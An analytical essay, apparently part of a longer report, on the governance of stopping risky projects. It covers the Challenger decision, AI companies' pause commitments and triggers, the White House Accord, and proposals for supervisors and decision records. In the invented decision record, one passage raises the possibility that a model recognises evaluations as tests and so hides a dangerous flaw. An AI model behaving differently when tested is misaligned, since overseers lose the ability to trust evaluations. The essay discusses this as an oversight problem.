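The night before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, Thiokol's engineers told NASA managers by phone that the rings might not seal. Robert Lund, the company's vice-president for engineering, recommended not launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest previous launch. George Hardy of NASA said that the recommendation appalled him but that he would not launch against it. His colleague Lawrence Mulloy asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April.

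Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to confer privately and took about half an hour. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued again for waiting. Then Jerald Mason, the most senior manager in the room, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, agreed to recommend a launch without any new data and without polling the engineers. Boisjoly later testified that the engineers had been expected to "prove beyond a shadow of a doubt that it was not safe", the reverse of normal practice.

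The Rogers Commission, which investigated the Challenger disaster for President Reagan, concluded in June 1986 that Thiokol's managers had changed their position at NASA's urging "to accommodate a major customer". It also found that the officials who gave final approval did not know that Thiokol had first recommended against launching or that its engineers still objected.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave a different account in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She found that the managers had broken no rules and did not believe they were gambling with lives. Since 1981, engineers and managers had repeatedly found damage to the seals, analysed it and judged it acceptable, until damage looked normal, a process Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance. That night, NASA's managers asked for numbers, as they always did. The engineers had few, and had to admit that one of the leaks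 had happened on a warm day.

Vaughan better explains why experienced people did not notice that they had reversed the burden of proof. But the pressure still mattered, since Thiokol changed its answer within half an hour of hearing that its customer disliked the first one.

The burden of proof also affects which analysis people do. The engineers presented only the flights with damaged seals, and those showed no clear link between damage and temperature. The commission later looked at every flight and found damaged seals on four of the 21 launches at 61°F (16°C) or warmer and on all the colder ones. Someone who had to prove that a cold launch was safe would have had good reason to compare all the flights.

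A single reform did not fix this at NASA. After the shuttle Columbia was lost in 2003, investigators found that engineers worried about damage to its wing again had to prove that the situation was unsafe.

The opposite rule, which requires proof that a project is safe, has weaknesses too. If nobody says how much proof is enough, critics can always ask for more. And if a project's supporters also judge the proof, they may accept weak proof, as OpenAI did with the safety case for its September training run.

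### Triggers, and why promises to stop are hard to believe

A trigger is a condition, written down in advance, that requires a stop when met. It mainly counters escalation of commitment, because people can write it before they have a failing project to defend. In a 1992 experiment by Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw, people put less money into a failing product if they had first set a minimum result it had to reach.

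Stock exchanges use triggers that halt trading when prices fall by a set amount. These work well because everyone can see the price and the halt is short. A frontier model's capabilities are much harder to measure, and a stop could cost its developer far more.

The more a leader would lose by keeping a promise, the less believable it is. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained the problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). Suppose a government wants nobody to build houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never build a dam there. Once people have houses on the plain, though, its best choice is to build the dam and protect them. People foresee this and build anyway, so the promise fails even if the government is sincere and competent.

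A company's promise to stop has the same weakness. The company makes the promise to reassure lawmakers, attract careful researchers or encourage rivals to promise the same, and it gets those benefits long before the condition for stopping is met. Suppose the company would then lose 100 by stopping, but only 30, through damage to its reputation, by breaking the promise. It would do better to break the promise, and anyone who knew the figures could predict that.

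A penalty of more than 70 would make the promise believable, but California's fines for breaking a published safety framework are far too small to do that. The other remedy is to give the decision to someone who would not lose by stopping, much as governments have let independent central banks set interest rates.

### Do companies' own triggers bind?

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria, drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" when describing whether they would pause development, and it was unclear who could veto a decision. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept.

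A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so immature science is not the only reason for the low scores. But the scores don't show which companies would actually stop, because the researchers marked only documents, and a company can ignore a precise policy or stop despite a vague one. The researchers also used a standard that their own organisation had helped to write.

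Some companies make their promises depend on what competitors do. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause saying it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before adjusting them, OpenAI would have to confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", which presumably means more protective than the competitor's.

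That last condition usefully stops OpenAI's safeguards from falling below the competitor's, but it still lets OpenAI lower them to the level of the least careful company. OpenAI also decides for itself whether the conditions have been met. There appears to be no public record of it using the clause. In August 2026 it was rewriting the whole framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

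In its first policy, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It kept a similar commitment in the 2024 version and dropped it in February 2026. A board member wrote that the company no longer wanted to be "tying [ourselves] to the mast", according to Semafor.

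In the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders think Anthropic broke its word, and some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. In Anthropic's defence, it had always called the policy a living document, and it announced the change openly instead of waiting for a trigger and then ignoring it. But the change is also what Kydland and Prescott would predict. A company's promise to stop looks worse to it as the time nears when stopping would hurt, even if everyone there is sincere.

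The current policy still contains promises to delay, but only in certain situations. Under the policy, a model counts as "highly capable" if it crosses a threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
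| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To match or exceed their protection overall, and delay until it can |
| A competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

These promises are easier to believe than the old one because Anthropic would give up less by keeping them. But they apply only when Anthropic knows a lot about its competitors. The first will seldom apply because, as Dario Amodei has pointed out, the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. The second could support a common standard, but if every company waits for strong evidence about the others, none of them is bound by it.

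### The threshold Anthropic met in November

Anthropic can meet the threshold for automating AI research in two ways. A model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or the company could "observe or expect" AI progress at double the normal rate (two years' progress in one), plausibly because of automation. If a normal year made a developer's training effort 9 times as effective, a year at double the rate would make it 81 times as effective.

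On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met this threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that a day earlier the company had judged that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this uncertain. The two judgements are consistent because the one given to investors was about the company's direction rather than a single model.

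Letting an expectation count toward the trigger is sensible, because a trigger that depended on measurements alone might be met too late. Progress can be measured only after the research that produced it, and Anthropic admitted that it had noticed a past acceleration only afterwards. METR calculated from the company's unredacted August report that progress was already 1.97 times the baseline. But outsiders cannot check an expectation, and Zinner points out that Anthropic did not name the future models or publish how much acceleration it expected.

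If the threshold is met, Anthropic's policy calls for ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of AI development that other AI systems check for problems, more systematic alignment tests, and reports with outside review. It does not require the company to stop anything. Anthropic had redefined the threshold twice since February, most recently in July. The July change excluded cases in which AI greatly speeds up research but overall progress stays level or slows. The company recorded these changes publicly, and its reasoning may be sound, but the threshold cannot restrain the company much while the company keeps redefining it.

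Anthropic slowed down that autumn, though its policy did not require it to. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reported on 30 November that the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. It would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve future ones, though Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days for the industry. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Because the slowdown depended on managers' judgement, they could choose to do less next time.

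One part of the current policy does limit managers. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models would create the danger anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. The trust could then refuse, though it otherwise cannot block a model. A check is useful here because a company under pressure can nearly always argue that someone else will go ahead anyway.

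### A name on every decision

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke and colleagues, October 2026) proposes three measures. The first is to name an owner for every consequential decision and record beforehand who supplied the evidence, who objected, and whether anyone could still stop or undo the result. If the owner overrides a warning, the override appears in the public summary. This measure addresses diffusion of responsibility, which can lead a committee to approve something that no member would have approved alone.

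Naming the person responsible for a decision could also make that person too cautious. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge this risk and give the example of a surgeon who keeps his death rate low by refusing the sickest patients. In 2003, David Dranove and colleagues reported that after New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart surgery, surgeons there operated on healthier patients, and sicker patients did worse.

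The effect of naming the official in charge depends on what that official already stands to gain and lose. Suppose that in the invented project with a 10 per cent chance of a dangerous flaw, naming the official raises their personal loss from a failure from 20 to 60.

| Official's gain if the system works | Benefit to the official of testing before deployment, when unnamed | The same benefit, when named | Official's best choice when named |
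|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7 | 3.9 | Test first |
| 1 | 1.51 | 4.71 | Shut down, even though testing first is better for everyone |

An official who gains 10 from success had little reason to wait for a test, and being named gives them a stronger one. An official who gains only 1 chose well before being named, but now expects to lose 0.39 by testing and then deploying a system that passes, so shutting down looks safer. Naming someone therefore helps most where people gain a lot from going ahead, as the managers of AI companies usually do, and is more likely to do harm in a regulator's office.

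Rosenbacke and colleagues would reduce this harm by judging how the owner decided instead of how things turned out. Simonson and Staw's experiment supports this approach, since people held responsible for their reasoning put less into the failing product than people held responsible for results. Requiring the same record for a refusal, including who will go without the technology, would also help, because otherwise only the person who approves something has to explain the decision.

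### A supervisor and two clocks

The second proposal would place a supervisor inside each company. The supervisor would have the same access as an employee and could stop the company from starting very large training runs, releasing very capable models, or letting agents work outside a closed environment. The company could not dismiss the supervisor, and a fund shared by several companies would pay for the position. This addresses both private payoffs and commercial pressure.

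A supervisor with real authority can still fail by not using it. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the Swiss financial regulator, which had worried about the bank Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023. They would also record the supervisor's decisions not to act. A company facing a very costly stop could withdraw from the contract that creates the supervisor, so they think the arrangement eventually needs a law.

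The third proposal is for each company to publish how long it takes to build a new model and how long an independent team takes to check it. Suppose a company finishes a model every 16 weeks, but its only review team needs 20 weeks to check each one. The team falls four weeks further behind with each model, so after four models it is 16 weeks behind, which is long enough for the company to build another model. This delay alone would not require the company to stop, but the company would also state in advance which checks it must finish before the next step, and it would have to stop if they were unfinished.

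A company can shorten the checking time by narrowing the check, so these figures alone are weak evidence about safety. Rosenbacke and colleagues admit that companies will try to game them, and that rules "do not eliminate discretion; they relocate it" to whoever measures the trigger.

Under the proposals, companies would for now only publish who holds each power, along with their records, timings and rules. One company could do this alone without slowing down, which makes it more likely to happen but also limits what it can achieve. For example, a chief executive could publish a clear statement that nobody else can stop a model. The proposals are untested. The paper lists fifty older practices that resemble them, from referees to quarantine, but its writers chose the list, and three of the writers disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions.

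### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists the four layers of control that each company agreed to set up:

- controls during training and deployment, covering cyber, biological and chemical dangers and unintended hacking by models;
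- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an outside auditor that checks them independently;
- an independent committee of the board that reads the audits and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The third and fourth layers address weaknesses in the current system, because managers now judge most of the evidence about their own models. But the accord, which Trump called "morally binding", has no formal enforcement. Kumari's *US AI accord* reports that it also leaves each company to find its own auditor and sets no common testing method. None of the four layers sets conditions under which a project must stop or gives an outsider the power to stop it.

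Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei, who signed the accord, called it "a start", while David Sacks, who did not sign it, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The accord says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*.

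The accord has had some effect. In November OpenAI named four outside evaluators, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, and linked its agreements with them to the accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the evaluators can see unreleased models, source code and training data, depending on the task, and that METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. This is much better access than outsiders usually get, but it does not include the authority to stop a project. OpenAI had also promised to admit outside evaluators before the accord existed, so it might have made these agreements anyway.

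### Dissent and recusal

A written dissent rule is meant to keep bad news from being softened as it moves up an organisation. A critic's written objection goes to the decision-maker unedited, and the decision-maker must answer it in writing before acting. If this rule had been in place in 1986, the officials who approved the Challenger launch would at least have known that the engineers still objected.

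Critics also need protection. Anthropic's policy allows anonymous reports of violations, forbids retaliation, and sends complaints about the manager in charge of the policy to someone on the board. It also bars the company from using non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns. This protection is weakest when a warning involves confidential information, as the dispute over OpenAI's three dismissed researchers shows. Companies could prevent some of these disputes by writing down which outsiders staff may talk to and what they may share.

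If someone formally objects to every release, dissent may also become a routine that managers ignore. Counting the decisions that changed after an objection would be a better way to detect this than counting objections.

Recusal means someone with a personal stake in a decision takes no part in making it. It addresses private payoffs and biased advice without the problems of disclosure. The recused person can still supply facts, as Amazon did about Fable 5.

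Recusal is hard to apply inside an AI company because nearly everyone who understands the model also owns shares. Anthropic deals with this in its outside reviews by barring reviewers who have a financial interest in the company or close personal ties to its staff, and its trust must approve the choice of reviewers. Governments can undermine recusal by granting waivers. But a strict rule may leave the decision to people who know too little to question what the experts tell them.

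### Ending a stop

Without an end date or a condition for restarting, a pause may continue because nobody wants to be blamed for ending it. A pause may also end too early because a launch date is near. Whoever orders the pause should therefore write down what evidence would end it and who will judge that evidence. Anthropic has promised to extend its delay beyond January if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security. This is better than a fixed date alone, but the company is judging its own progress.

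The order should also state whether work resumes or the stop continues if the date arrives and nobody has decided. Whichever outcome is automatic, the side that wants it only has to wait. The stop should continue for an action that nobody can undo, such as publishing a model's weights. For a hosted model that hospitals already use, the stop should normally lapse unless someone renews it with written reasons. Under that rule, the government would have had to publish its reasons within days to keep its order against Fable 5 in force.

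### When nobody has seen the danger before

Fixed rules work best for dangers that people already understand. Anthropic's 2023 policy required stronger safeguards once a model reached a set level of ability to copy itself and survive without human help. A year later the company decided that models at that level did not need those safeguards, so following the rule would have cost money for little benefit. A list of triggers can also miss a danger, and few people writing one in 2023 would have foreseen the Hugging Face intrusion.

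Leaders who decide case by case can adapt to surprises, but they also leave the decision open to pressure from anyone. Kydland and Prescott's argument for rules over discretion applies especially to a new danger, because someone can always say the rule wasn't written for this case.

The best compromise is to make stopping easier than continuing. Managers and supervisors should be free to order a short stop for a reason that no rule covers. Once a written trigger is met, they should need someone outside the project to sign an exception and give reasons before they continue. That outsider could be an official, under the bills that would let officials block a model, or a supervisor of the kind that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose. Short stops will interrupt some harmless work, and officials may abuse them, so each stop should expire quickly unless someone justifies it.

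### A model decision record

The record below applies these rules to the invented project. The company, people and dates are also invented. One clean test has lowered the estimated chance of a dangerous flaw from 10 per cent to 2.4 per cent, which is still above the company's ceiling of 1 per cent.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision and date | Retain the model Heron for testing and do not deploy it; 3 March 2027 |
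| Owner | Joan Pettifer, chief executive |
| Options compared | Deploy now: +49. Run a second test and deploy if it is clean: +68. Shut down: 0 |
| Trigger | No deployment above a 1 per cent chance of a dangerous flaw; the board set this in June 2026 |
| Burden of proof | The Heron team must show that the chance is below 1 per cent; an outside reviewer judges the evidence |
| Interests | Pettifer and the head of sales own shares. The head of sales supplied revenue figures and had no vote. Two directors without shares must approve any release |
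| Dissent | An engineer, whose name the supervisor holds, objected that Heron may recognise both tests as tests, so the second could miss the same flaw |
| Reply | Accepted. A different team will run the second test, using tasks copied from real work |
| Stop authority | Tom Reyes, outside supervisor, can halt testing at any time; he last practised a halt on 11 February |
| Cost of waiting | Forty hospitals go without a tool for repairing software for six weeks; they keep the older model |
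| If the second test is clean | The chance of a flaw falls to about 0.5 per cent if the tests' errors are independent. Deploy if the reviewer agrees that they are |
| If it flags a flaw | The chance rises to about 16.5 per cent. End the project |
| Expiry | 14 April. If there is no result by then, Heron stays undeployed and the board must choose within seven days between another test and permanent shutdown |
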